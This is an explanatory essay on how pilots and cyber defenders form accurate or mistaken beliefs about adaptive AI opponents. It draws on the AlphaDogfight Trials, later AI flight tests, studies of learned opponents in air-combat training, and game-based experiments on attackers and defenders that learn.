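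Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many of its competitors seemed to do so 50 times a second. Bell thinks this made its flying smoother and its aim steadier. The agent's network turned the current situation directly into control movements, without predicting where either aircraft would go. A pilot who kept losing to it might still reasonably have thought it was reading their intentions.

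The rules barred the agents from learning during the trial events, so any change in the fights from one round to the next came from Banger flying differently or from different starting positions.

### Banger's five fights

Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. He first followed his training rules, then tried to work out the methods of the AI agent, Falco, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He survived longer in each round but never hit Falco.

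Most of the fights ended quickly at the merge, when two aircraft meet and pass each other. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the first passes by turning sharply out of the geometric plane in which the two aircraft were manoeuvring. He then took the fight down to the "hard deck", a minimum altitude that stands in for the ground.

This was a good place to look for a weakness. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials, Heron's agents had gone through the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations. But Heron had concentrated on fixing this before the final, and Falco stayed above the hard deck. Banger's tactic might have beaten an earlier version, much as Kasparov's plans for the 1997 rematch suited the Deep Blue of 1996.

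A pilot in China tried a similar tactic in a fight between two small real drones, flying one by remote control while AI flew the other. According to South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, the human dived to lure the AI's drone into the ground, but it moved into position and waited for the human's drone to pull up. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human couldn't shake off the AI's drone.

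Since Falco didn't change, Banger's longer survival is some evidence that he was learning to fight it. The evidence is weak, because there were only five fights and they started from different altitudes. The score alone also leaves his chances against Falco uncertain, since a pilot with a 45% chance of winning each fight would still lose 5–0 about one time in 20.

The record of shots is more convincing. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Commander Price of the US Navy fighter squadron VFA-154 counted 15 valid gun shots by Falco and none by Banger. If each shot had been equally likely to go to either side, Falco would have taken all 15 about once in 33,000 contests. Shots in the same fight are not independent, but Falco was almost certainly better under those rules.

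People who only read about the contest could easily be misled. War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) gives the result as 15–0, which apparently counts shots rather than fights. The South China Morning Post's article on the drones says that Heron's system defeated "some of the most experienced F-16 pilots", but it had faced only one.

### How the simulator could mislead a pilot

The contest's simulator and rules had several features that a real fight would not. Some made the AI look stronger than it would be in real combat, and others made it look weaker.

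Falco received perfect information about both aircraft. The organisers tried to give Banger something similar through a virtual-reality headset, which showed the opponent's range and closing speed and enlarged its aircraft. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* notes that this only partly matched what the AI had. In a real fight, a pilot can lose sight of an opponent in the sun or behind their own aircraft, and sensors can lose track of it too. A pilot who had fought Falco only in the simulator would therefore probably overestimate how well it would fight with real sensors, and couldn't learn how to hide from it.

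The lack of physical strain, by contrast, could lead a pilot who had fought Falco only from a chair to underestimate its advantage in a long fight. In the last fight, both aircraft turned for a prolonged period at 9 g, which in a real jet would have pressed Banger into his seat with nine times his normal weight. Price explains that Banger would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to avoid blacking out. Price once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Banger's most successful tactic, drawing out the fight, would also have been the most exhausting one in the air.

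The simulated gun made shooting easier. It was an invisible cone, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, that did damage whenever the other aircraft was inside it. At its far end, the cone's width was:

2 × 3,000 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 52 feet

That is slightly more than the length of an F-16. At 1,000 feet the cone was only 17 feet wide, so keeping a target inside it still took precise flying. But neither side had to decide when to pull the trigger, a skill that Bell says would have been hard to teach Falco because examples are so sparse. Real bullets also take most of a second to travel 3,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim well ahead of a target crossing in front. The cone applied to both sides and can't by itself explain why Falco won. But it rewarded steady pointing, at which Falco was particularly good, so a pilot would probably overestimate how often such an agent could score kills with a real gun.

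Falco's usual attack was a gunshot from nearly head-on. Price says that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to aim and fire while also avoiding a collision. Falco could adjust its controls ten times a second, so it could correct its aim about 30 times in one pass. US pilots are not used to this shot because their training rules require them to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid firing from angles too close to head-on. The Center for Public Integrity describes the AI flying within 100 feet of a collision, and notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy that close may fly into the wreckage.

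This difference in habits could lead pilots to misjudge the AI. Banger said that he might not be comfortable taking a head-on shot and that the AI exploited this. Some of Falco's advantage therefore came from a habit that pilots could change, and a pilot who put it all down to superior flying would overestimate the AI. A pilot who dismissed the shots as cheating would underestimate it, because an enemy wouldn't follow American peacetime safety rules. To find out how much the habit mattered, trainers could let pilots practise head-on shots in the simulator for a week and then repeat the contest.

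Pilots can form mistaken beliefs from practice against people too. According to Price, training fights often continue after an exchange of missile shots so that both pilots get more practice. They arrive at the debrief pleased with their gun footage, and discover from the recordings that the other aircraft would have hit them with a missile much earlier.

### What a pilot could take from the contest

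Banger said he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust the AI's fine control and ability to score kills, and that he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him. He trusted the AI with a particular function rather than trusting AI pilots generally, and the fights gave him good reason for this trust.

Apart from the head-on shots, Price was impressed by how efficiently Falco used its energy (in air combat, speed and height) and by its ability to sustain hard turns. He thought AI could probably take a valid missile shot faster than he could, given the same data. That forecast is reasonable, but he was extrapolating, since nobody fired a missile in the contest. He also warned that the information Falco received would be hard to provide in a real aircraft.

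An AI agent's precise control should carry over to real aircraft fairly well if the simulator models the aircraft accurately. Its energy management should too, although in a real jet it would have to work from imperfect measurements. Pilots should also be ready for an AI opponent to attack aggressively at the merge, since rules and a sense of self-preservation may not restrain it.

But an agent's aggression depends on what its developers reward. They could make it more cautious by penalising near-collisions. Overt Defense's report on the same trials describes an agent from another company, Perspecta Labs, that fled from its opponent and tried the same approach the next day without success. A pilot who had fought only Falco could easily have concluded, wrongly, that all AI pilots are aggressive.

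The organisers recorded the results and asked Banger for his opinion, but the main accounts of the trial don't report any test of whether he could predict Falco's moves. A simple test would have been to pause recordings of Falco's other fights and ask him what it would do next. DARPA was more interested in earning fighter pilots' respect, which the programme's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, describes as the goal in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). He also acknowledges that the AI had beaten the pilot in a "limited environment". Pilots would be right to respect how well Falco aimed, but that respect could also lead them to expect too much from an agent in a real aircraft.

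### The Chinese simulator

*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, reported on 12 June 2021 that pilots were fighting an AI in simulated dogfights. Fang Guoyu, a group leader in an air force brigade who had done well in a real air combat exercise, said that the AI in his brigade's simulator was not difficult to beat at first, but that "each engagement became a chance for it to improve". According to an English summary in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted in The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*, Fang narrowly beat the AI with a carefully planned tactic, and it beat him with the same tactic in the next session.

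In *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Tate adds that Fang eventually could not win at all. *PLA Daily* did not describe the scenarios, so Tate could only infer that they were mainly close-range fights.

The story rests on testimony in state media, and there is no published data on how many fights Fang flew or how often he won. The newspaper may have wanted to make Chinese technology look impressive, although that meant publicising a top pilot's defeats. The claim is still plausible, because military simulators can include opponents that learn.

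Even if Fang accurately described what happened in the fights, the system may not have learned the tactic from him. Tate reports that pilots from the brigade helped develop the system, so one of them may have added it, or it may already have been there. Suppose the system chose at random among ten tactics, and 20 pilots each beat it once using one of the ten. Each pilot would have a 10% chance of meeting their own tactic in the next session, and the chance that this would happen to at least one of them is:

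1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A journalist would naturally choose to write about that pilot. A copy of the system saved before Fang's win would show whether it already used the tactic.

If the system did copy Fang, he was right to conclude that a winning tactic wouldn't work for long in that simulator. The same belief would have been wrong about Falco, because a pilot who found a way to beat it could have used it again in the next round. It might also be wrong about a real enemy. A simulator opponent can study the recording of a loss and come back the next day, but after a real aircraft is shot down, the enemy can learn from the fight only if the aircraft had already transmitted a record of it to others.

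### Measuring pilots' trust

The AlphaDogfight Trials led into a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which put AI agents into real aircraft. The programme's web page, *ACE*, says the programme will "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in combat autonomy. Increasing trust and calibrating it can conflict. Suppose a pilot thinks that an AI can fly 70% of manoeuvres safely, and a new display raises that estimate to 85%. The display improves the pilot's calibration if the true figure is 90%, because the error falls from 20 percentage points to five, but worsens it if the true figure is 75%, because the error doubles from five points to ten.

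Two groups worked on measuring trust for ACE. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory announced in *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting* that it was collecting trust data with an L-29, a small training jet. The company SoarTech developed a method for modelling and measuring pilots' trust in dogfighting software, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). SoarTech also tested a display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was.

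*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) reports an experiment, partly funded by ACE, with pilots in aircraft performing real combat manoeuvres. An autonomous system was supposedly flying the aircraft, but the researchers only simulated the autonomy. During the manoeuvres, the pilots worked on other combat tasks, with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. The researchers measured the pilots' trust, workload and task performance, and tracked where they looked. With the attention system, trust and performance increased and workload fell.

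Measuring where pilots look is useful because it doesn't depend on what they say. A pilot who says they trust an autopilot but keeps checking it may trust it less than they admit. Higher trust was an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the system too little before. The experiment also didn't involve an AI opponent, so it can't show what pilots believe about one.

### When the agents left the simulator

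ACE's test aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 an AI agent flew it in a dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, while another pilot sat in the X-62A's cockpit for safety. Officials described the results as impressive, but Breaking Defense (2024) reports that they withheld the wins and losses for national security reasons.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave the closest thing to a public score in May 2024, after recently flying in the aircraft. He said that the AI and a pilot with more than 2,000 flight hours were "roughly an even fight", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Banger, who had similar experience, had lost 5–0 in the simulator. The simulator's artefacts may explain the difference, but the agents and the conditions were also different. Kendall was arguing for more autonomy at the time and did not publish any data. If Kendall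 was right, a pilot who had taken the 5–0 result as a forecast for real aircraft would have expected too much of the AI in 2024.

Kendall's estimate may now be out of date. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range. In July, DARPA (2026) had announced flights by an AI agent in a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, so the work no longer depends on a unique experimental aircraft.

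Engineers have also begun to test AI agents without the perfect information they had in the simulator. In August 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that AI agents in the X-62A had made 27 intercepts over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. Such a sensor detects an aircraft's heat and shows its direction, but distance is harder to judge. An intercept is also simpler than a dogfight, so these flights don't show whether an agent using that sensor could aim as well as Falco did in the simulator.

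In May and June 2025, Saab tested an agent at longer range in Sweden, using a Gripen E fighter flown by Centaur, from the German company Helsing. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes the third flight, in which Centaur manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range and cued its own pilot to fire simulated missiles. It used data from the aircraft's sensors and a separate radar aircraft. In some runs, the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. A pilot who flew against it with and without that data could learn how much its strength depended on outside data.

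Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, concluded from the flights that it was "not a given" that a human pilot would win against an opponent with AI support. He added that some pilots still had a chance, but that this would change fast. His experience makes his opinion worth taking seriously, but he works for a company developing the system, and the report gives no scores or record of earlier forecasts to judge it by.

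Helsing's vice-president for AI, Antoine Bordes, said Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's experience in a few hours. Aviation Week had credited Falco with 30 years. These figures describe the amount of practice and can mislead about ability. More practice at gunfights would not have given Falco a strategy for missiles. Helsing (2025) says the technology uses self-play, and Bordes considered it an advantage that developers can update the agent quickly. What a Gripen D pilot learns about Centaur on one flight may therefore be out of date by the next.

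### Pilots who train against learned opponents

Researchers in the Netherlands and Sweden have studied how opponents trained by machine learning could be used in ordinary training. For *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) worked with the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) on opponents for long-range air combat. Sixteen active Dutch F-16 pilots, and one former pilot who stood in for a colleague, flew in teams of four against teams of simulated enemies. Professionals had written the enemies' behaviour in four scenarios, and machine learning had produced it in the other four. The pilots did not know which was which.

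The learning method, dynamic scripting, chooses from a list of hand-written rules and gives more weight to those that lead to wins. The program practised for 80 simulated encounters. Toubman froze its rules before the pilots' session, so their opponents did not adapt during it.

Five weapons instructors then watched recordings and rated the enemies on nine criteria. The ratings for hand-written and learned behaviour were statistically equivalent on six of them, including intelligence, where the averages were 2.9 and 3.0 out of 5. The instructors rated the learned enemies higher for how often they came close enough to threaten the pilots (3.9 against 3.2). Toubman didn't ask the instructors to guess which enemies had learned, but the ratings suggest that they would have found it difficult.

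In a preliminary test, two other instructors said they couldn't judge the enemies' intelligence without knowing how experienced the human pilots were, so Toubman gave the five instructors this information. This makes sense because a mediocre opponent can look clever against a beginner. Trainees have the same problem when they judge an opponent, and they usually know less about their own skill than their instructor does.

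Toubman concluded that the learned opponents were suitable for training "to a moderate extent" and that researchers still had to measure their training value. His first learned opponents sometimes switched back and forth between attacking and defending. This could be quite effective in automated simulations, but it looked so unlike human behaviour that Toubman changed the method to prevent it. The change made sense for pilots preparing to fight people, but it might lead them to wrongly expect an AI-controlled aircraft to fight like a person. The study didn't measure what the pilots believed about the AI.

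For *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, Källström, Granlund and Heintz interviewed three experienced pilots from the Swedish air force and Saab and surveyed 25. The pilots said that simulated opponents shouldn't execute every missile shot and evasive turn perfectly, and should make the kinds of mistakes people make so that trainees could learn to exploit them. Human role-players already make small mistakes on purpose for this reason. If an AI opponent did the same, a trainee could take a deliberate mistake for a failure mode of the AI, as in the exercise with two intercepts.

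The surveyed pilots also considered it very important at every stage of training to be able to explain an opponent's behaviour in the debrief, for example why it fired a missile. An accurate explanation could correct a pilot's mistaken belief about the opponent. Källström and colleagues point out that behaviour is easier to explain when it comes from hand-written rules than from a neural network, because the reasons for a network's decisions are hard to extract. Their survey measured what pilots wanted from opponents and did not test whether explanations made pilots' beliefs more accurate.

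*Adaptive computer-generated forces for simulator-based training* (Teng, Tan and Teow, 2013) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to measuring pilots' beliefs. Fighter pilots flew against learned opponents, some that adapted and some that didn't. According to Toubman, the pilots rated both kinds on six qualities, including how predictable, intelligent and adaptive they seemed. Researchers could compare such ratings with what each opponent actually did to test whether pilots notice real adaptation. The pilots would have to rate the opponents without knowing which ones adapted, because players in the placebo experiments with computer games often perceived adaptation that wasn't there.

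This kind of test has since become easier to run. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected learned agents to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulator, so that people can fly against them in real time. Van Oijen and Toubman's 2021 survey included VR-Forces, and none of the packages it covered advertised machine learning at the time. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that agents rewarded as a team developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training, although recognising a tactic after seeing it is easier than predicting it.

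## Cyber defence: learning against attackers that learn

Outsiders can rarely check what a pilot concluded about a simulated opponent, because air forces publish so little about how the opponent works. Psychologists who study cyber defence can check what their players learned, because they write the attacker that hundreds of people play against. They know its rule exactly and can calculate how well someone who understood it would have done. To make this possible, they reduce network defence to a small game that leaves out most of what makes the job hard.

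### A hundred rounds against an unknown attacker

For *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017), 927 Americans played a game online as the defender of a network. In each round, the defender either surveils the network or rests, while a computer-controlled attacker either hacks it or waits. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. These are the defender's points:

| | Attacker hacks | Attacker waits |
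|---|---|---|
| **Defender surveils** | +3 | −2 |
| **Defender rests** | −10 | 0 |

Each person started with 200 points and played 100 rounds against one of three attackers. The random attacker hacked in half of the rounds. The minimax attacker, named after a cautious strategy from game theory, hacked at random in two rounds out of 15. The adaptive attacker used fictitious play, a method that dates from 1951. It counted how often the defender had surveilled so far and chose the action that would score best against someone who kept surveilling at that rate. Only the third attacker is an adaptive opponent, since the other two never changed their strategies.

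The players didn't know which attacker they were facing, only that it was preprogrammed and trying to take as many of their points as possible. They saw neutral labels such as "option A". After every round they learned what both sides had done.

| Attacker | Best possible average | Players' average | How often players surveilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | 156 | 82% |
| Minimax | 66.7 | 67 | 47% |
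| Adaptive | 395.5 | 132 | 67% |

Against the random attacker, surveilling gains 3 points half the time and loses 2 points the other half, so it earns half a point per round on average. Resting loses 5 points per round on average. The best plan is therefore to surveil every time, and players did so more often as the game went on.

The minimax attacker hacks at exactly the rate that makes a defender's expected loss 1⅓ points a round, whether they surveil or rest. Every defender can therefore expect to finish with 66.7 points, even one who knows the attacker's strategy perfectly, so scores against this attacker can't be used to measure what players learned. Moisan and Gonzalez write that people found this attacker easy to exploit, which is hard to reconcile with their own calculation.

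### How to beat the adaptive attacker

The adaptive attacker offered the most points to anyone who understood it. Suppose the defender has surveilled in a share *s* of the rounds so far. If the defender continues at that rate, the attacker can expect these gains:

hacking: 10(1 − *s*) − 3*s* = 10 − 13*s*

waiting: 2*s*

Hacking is better only when *s* is below two thirds. A defender who knows this can work out each move in advance, surveil when a hack is coming, and rest when it isn't. The first rounds would go like this:

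| Round | Surveillance rate so far | Attacker | Defender | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | picks at random | surveils | +0.5 on average |
| 2 | 100% | waits | rests | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | hacks | surveils | +3 |
| 4 | 67% | waits | rests | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | hacks | surveils | +3 |
| 6 | 60% | hacks | surveils | +3 |
| 7 | 67% | waits | rests | 0 |

From round 5, the defender repeatedly surveils for two rounds and rests for one, earning 6 points every three rounds. Over 100 rounds, the defender is surveilling during 65 hacks, which earns 195 points, and the first round adds half a point on average. With the initial 200 points, the average final score is 395.5.

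On average, players surveilled 67% of the time, which is almost exactly the right rate, but often at the wrong moments. Someone who surveils at random two thirds of the time can expect to finish with 66.7 points against any attacker. The players' 132 points were only about a fifth of the way from that score to the score for perfect timing.

The rate is poor evidence of insight, because the attacker's rule pushes people towards it. Players who surveilled less than two thirds of the time met more hacks, which would encourage them to surveil more, and those who surveilled more than that met fewer. This may be why their surveillance rates varied so little, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, compared with 19 against the random attacker.

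The game came in three versions with the same average payoffs. In the "certain" version, surveilling during a hack always gained 3 points. In the "risky" version, it gained 10 points 65% of the time and lost 10 points the other 35%, and players knew these odds. In the "uncertain" version, the odds were the same but players didn't know them. Against the adaptive attacker, players finished with 163 points in the certain version, 124 in the risky version and 107 in the uncertain version. Uncertainty made no significant difference against the other two attackers.

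Noisy results make a good decision hard to recognise. A defender who correctly expects a hack and surveils still loses 10 points about one time in three, and may conclude that the decision was wrong. Real defenders face the same difficulty, since an attack can succeed despite good work and nothing may go wrong after a careless decision.

In the version with certain results, players did as well against the adaptive attacker as against the random one, which averaged 159 points. So judging by points alone, the paper's subtitle, which calls adaptive attackers "more challenging" than random ones, holds only for the versions with noisy results. But relative to what was possible, players did worse against the adaptive attacker in every version.

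### Being unpredictable to an opponent that only counts

Players may have been trying to hide their intentions. The best plan against the adaptive attacker switches between surveilling and resting in two rounds out of three. In the certain version, players switched in 44% of rounds, the rate expected from someone who surveils at random two thirds of the time (2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 44%). During the first 50 rounds, a statistical test found no pattern in about three quarters of these players' choices. Moisan and Gonzalez suggest that people deliberately played at random at first, then began to discover the benefits of regular alternation. The players' better scores fit this, although 163 is far from 395.5.

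Unpredictability is a sensible defence against an opponent that looks for patterns, but this attacker only counted. It would have missed even the simplest repeating pattern, and a player who repeated the right one would have taken points from it all game. A player could therefore have been right that the opponent was adapting and still chosen a poor response because they didn't know what it was adapting to.

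We can't tell how many players reasoned like this, because the experiment recorded their choices and not their beliefs. Some may have thought they faced a clever opponent, and others may have chosen without much thought. The task took an average of five minutes and paid 88 cents, so few players probably worked out the attacker's rule on paper.

The scores can't separate knowing how the attacker behaves from beating it. The researchers could have tested that knowledge directly by pausing the game and asking each player to predict the attacker's next move. After the first round, the adaptive attacker's moves follow entirely from the defender's past choices, so a player who understood the rule could predict every one. No player can expect to predict the random attacker correctly more than half the time. Against the minimax attacker, a player who always predicted "wait" would be right in about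 87% of rounds but still couldn't earn more than anyone else.

### When people attack and the computer adapts

Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues reversed the roles in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms* by having 304 participants attack a network of five machines, some of which the computer had turned into decoys (honeypots). In each of 50 rounds, participants could attack one machine or pass. The screen showed how many points they would gain from each machine if it was real and lose if it was a decoy.

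The first group faced a defence that always protected the same two machines. The second faced a defence that chose between four arrangements at random, with fixed probabilities. The third faced an adaptive defence, which tended to protect machines where it had caught the attacker before but also tried machines it had protected less often.

| Defence | Best possible score | Participants' average |
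|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 750 | 612 |
| Random, with fixed odds | 447 on average | 248 |
| Adaptive | depends on earlier play | 173 |

Participants quickly worked out the unchanging defence. Against the random one, the best plan was to attack the same machine every time, even after hitting a decoy. That machine gave 15 points when it was real and cost 5 when it was a decoy, which happened in about 30% of rounds:

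0.697 × 15 − 0.303 × 5 ≈ 8.9 points a round

Over 50 rounds this comes to about 447. Participants earned little more than half of that. After hitting a decoy they often moved away, as if the defence had found them, although the next arrangement did not depend on where they had been.

Switching between machines made sense against the adaptive defence, and participants who faced it kept switching throughout the game. But they chose the best machine less often than the other groups did, a difference that became clear only after at least 20 rounds. Their low score alone is not evidence that they learned less, because the adaptive defence may have left fewer points to win.

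The adaptive defence had no model of an opponent. Its designers made the method for environments that don't react to it, and it adapted to people only because their attacks changed its records of where protection had succeeded. A participant who thought the computer was studying them would have been wrong about how it worked, but the belief could still have helped them avoid machines where it had just caught them.

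Participants didn't need to know anything about computer security. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a workshop paper on the same experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues argue that novices can stand in for expert hackers here because every attack on a real machine succeeds, so attackers only have to choose a target. That is reasonable if experts choose targets the same way novices do. But experts may also have expectations about how defenders behave, and the experiment can't show whether those would help or mislead them.

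### People who did outwit learning programs

These results might suggest that people are generally bad at working out adaptive opponents. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, found nearly the opposite. More than 600 people, most of them playing over the internet, ran a simulated firm that competed with one run by a computer. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose how much to produce. The more they produced between them, the lower the price:

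profit = (108 − total output) × own output

If both firms produce 36 units, each earns 1,296, and neither can gain by changing its own output. But if one firm commits to 54 units, the other does best by cutting back to 27. The first then earns 1,458 and the second earns 729.

Each person faced one of five learning programs without knowing which. One program, called best response, produced whatever would have been most profitable against the person's last choice. Another used fictitious play, the method Moisan and Gonzalez later used for their adaptive attacker. On average, people earned more than four of the five programs, including these two. Many did so by producing a lot, which led the program to produce less. Economists call this strategic teaching.

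One player found something better against best response, and repeated four outputs with slight variations:

| Player's output | Computer's output | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player floods the market and takes a small loss, the computer responds by producing nothing, and the player makes large profits while it recovers. Leaving aside random noise in the computer's choices, this earns 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle, which researchers worked out mathematically. The player left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him" in different games. This is unusually good evidence that the player understood how an adaptive opponent responded, because the cycle makes sense only if the player was predicting what the computer would do next.

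People did much better in the market game than in the security game because the market game rewards a crude approach. A player who produces a lot every round will make a best-response or fictitious-play program cut back, without needing to know the program's rule or time anything. In the security game, players can win points from the adaptive attacker only by surveilling and resting in the right order. Most participants in the market game could also see a table of all earlier rounds and play again, which made experimenting easier.

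Dürsch and colleagues cite earlier work by Coricelli in which people exploited a biased form of fictitious play in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The security game was also of this kind, so that feature alone doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the success in the market game may have come from a general belief about computers. People produced 33% more than the equilibrium amount against computers, but about 9% less in a similar experiment where they played against each other. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may have expected a program to be easier to fool than a person, or less stubborn. If so, they were right about four of the programs and wrong about the fifth, which copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. When a person produced a lot and earned more than this program, it also produced a lot, and both firms' profits fell. On average,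 first-time players earned less than half as much against it as they did against best response, fictitious play, or a trial-and-error program.

High scores were also a poor guide to understanding. Nine of the ten best scores came against the reinforcement learning program, which repeated outputs that had been profitable before and could get stuck on very low ones by chance. The top scorer, a first-time player who could see only the previous round, took most of the market when the program got stuck at about ten units. When asked for their strategy, this player wrote a German phrase meaning roughly "rule of thumb".

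### Attackers that learn from memory

The adaptive attacker in the security game weighted every past round equally, which people don't do. Gonzalez's group at Carnegie Mellon University has built more human-like attackers using instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience. The program stores each experience as an "instance" made up of the situation, its action and the payoff. To judge an option, it averages the payoffs from similar past experiences, giving more weight to those that are easier to recall because they are recent or frequent. Random noise makes its choices vary.

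Suppose an attacker of this kind has tried one machine three times. It gained 15 points nine rounds ago, gained 15 again four rounds ago, and lost 5 in the last round. In a simplified version without noise, each memory's weight is one divided by the square root of its age, so the weights are ⅓, ½ and 1:

(15 × ⅓ + 15 × ½ − 5 × 1) / (⅓ + ½ + 1) ≈ 4.1

The plain average of the three results is 8.3, so the extra weight on the recent loss has cut the attacker's estimate of the machine's value by half. If the attacker stays away for 15 rounds, all three memories age, their weights become more equal, and the estimate rises to about 7.7. The attacker is then likely to come back.

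A defender who saw this might say, fairly accurately, that the attacker had learned to avoid the machine, and later that it had forgotten or grown bold. But blocking an attack would keep the attacker away for only a few more rounds, and a short exercise could easily end with the defender still believing that the effect was permanent.

In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to compare an instance-based attacker, which learns from experience, with one that followed a carefully designed, efficient plan. The instance-based attacker could be harder to defend against, even though the other's plan was supposed to be optimal. The researchers suggest that the results could help in designing training for defenders. The simulation does not show whether people would understand an attacker better after facing one that learns, and a harder opponent can just as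 well confuse them.

### Learning a route

Another experiment by the group used human defenders and two attackers that didn't learn. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) had 120 people protect a simplified company network of seven machines. Each person played seven games of 25 moves against only one of the attackers. Beeline knew the network and headed straight for the most important server, while Meander explored each part of the network before moving on.

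People lost an average of 56 points a game against Beeline and 35 against Meander. A defender who did nothing would have lost 160 and 100, so people lost about 35% of the maximum in both cases. Those who faced Beeline lost fewer points and took more action in advance as they played more games, while those who faced Meander did not improve significantly.

Prebot and colleagues think that Beeline's direct route was easier to predict, so people could learn to anticipate it. They also acknowledge that people who faced Beeline had more room to improve, since they started badly and ended up only about as good as the others. A third game type could distinguish between these explanations by using an attacker that took a winding but fixed route and did as much damage as Beeline.

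The rise in advance action is the closest this experiment comes to measuring beliefs. If a defender blocks a machine before the attacker reaches it, they have probably predicted the attack. But the researchers also counted repeating a successful action as acting in advance, and a person can repeat what worked without knowing why it did. After the games, people answered a survey about perceived strategy, but the published results cover only what they did in the games. Since the survey and data are available online, other researchers could compare the answers with how the attackers worked.

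Participants with more background in security lost slightly more points than the others and spent more of their moves analysing machines. Prebot and colleagues mention this only briefly, and the correlations are weak. The game's design may explain the result, because analysing a machine used up a turn without stopping an attack, which gave the attacker a free move. Careful investigation is often good practice on a real network, but the game's scoring could teach novices that it is a waste of time.

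### AI attackers in cyber ranges

Professional defenders train in cyber ranges, isolated computer networks built for practising attack and defence. The attackers there have usually been people or scripts. Developers now also use agents that can plan an attack and carry it out. These agents are based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested such agents on several ranges, including two military-grade ones. Without active defenders, the attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the range. When the researchers added AI defenders, the success rate fell to between 0% and 55%.

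Trainees can draw different conclusions about an AI attacker depending on the defences it faces. A team that watches it on an undefended range may conclude that defence is hopeless, while a team that works alongside AI defenders may credit its own skill for a result that came mostly from the software. To find out how strong the attacker is against people, staff would have to run it against human defenders alone, with the same monitoring tools they use at work. The researchers found that monitoring was the critical factor in whether the attackers or the defenders did better.

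The experiments also compared AI models as defenders. A small model that an organisation can run on its own computers matched a leading model on some of the ranges. On one range it detected the attacker ten times as fast, in about 20 minutes. A team that had faced only one AI defender would have had little basis for judging the others, even on the same network.

Agents of this kind do not fit neatly into the categories of fixed and adaptive opponents. The underlying model usually stays the same throughout an exercise, but the agent can adapt during a session by keeping a record of what has happened and changing its plan when a defender blocks it. If staff clear the record, it starts the next session with no memory of the defenders. A trainee who sees the agent change course may wrongly expect it to remember them next week, while someone who has read that the model is fixed may wrongly expect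 it to try the same thing twice.

Companies already sell exercises with such attackers. *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* (Fussell, 2026) describes how IBM combines AI-driven attacks with crisis exercises for technical teams and executives. Fussell works for the company that sells the training, so the account is better evidence that such products exist than that they work.

### Using an AI and facing one

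In some exercises, participants use AI as a tool. NATO's cyber defence centre held Crossed Swords in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*). The exercise trains people in offensive operations, and it brought in AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The operators built and deployed agents themselves with OpenAI's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

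People who run an agent can learn things that its opponents can't, because they know what they asked it to do and can often read its records. They may see it misunderstand an instruction or give up on a plan that was working. A defender sees only the traces the agent leaves on the network, and may mistake an accident for a clever feint, as Kasparov's team may have done with Deep Blue's random move. But operators know their own instructions so well that they may underestimate how hard the agent is to understand from outside. Training on one side therefore can't replace training on the other.

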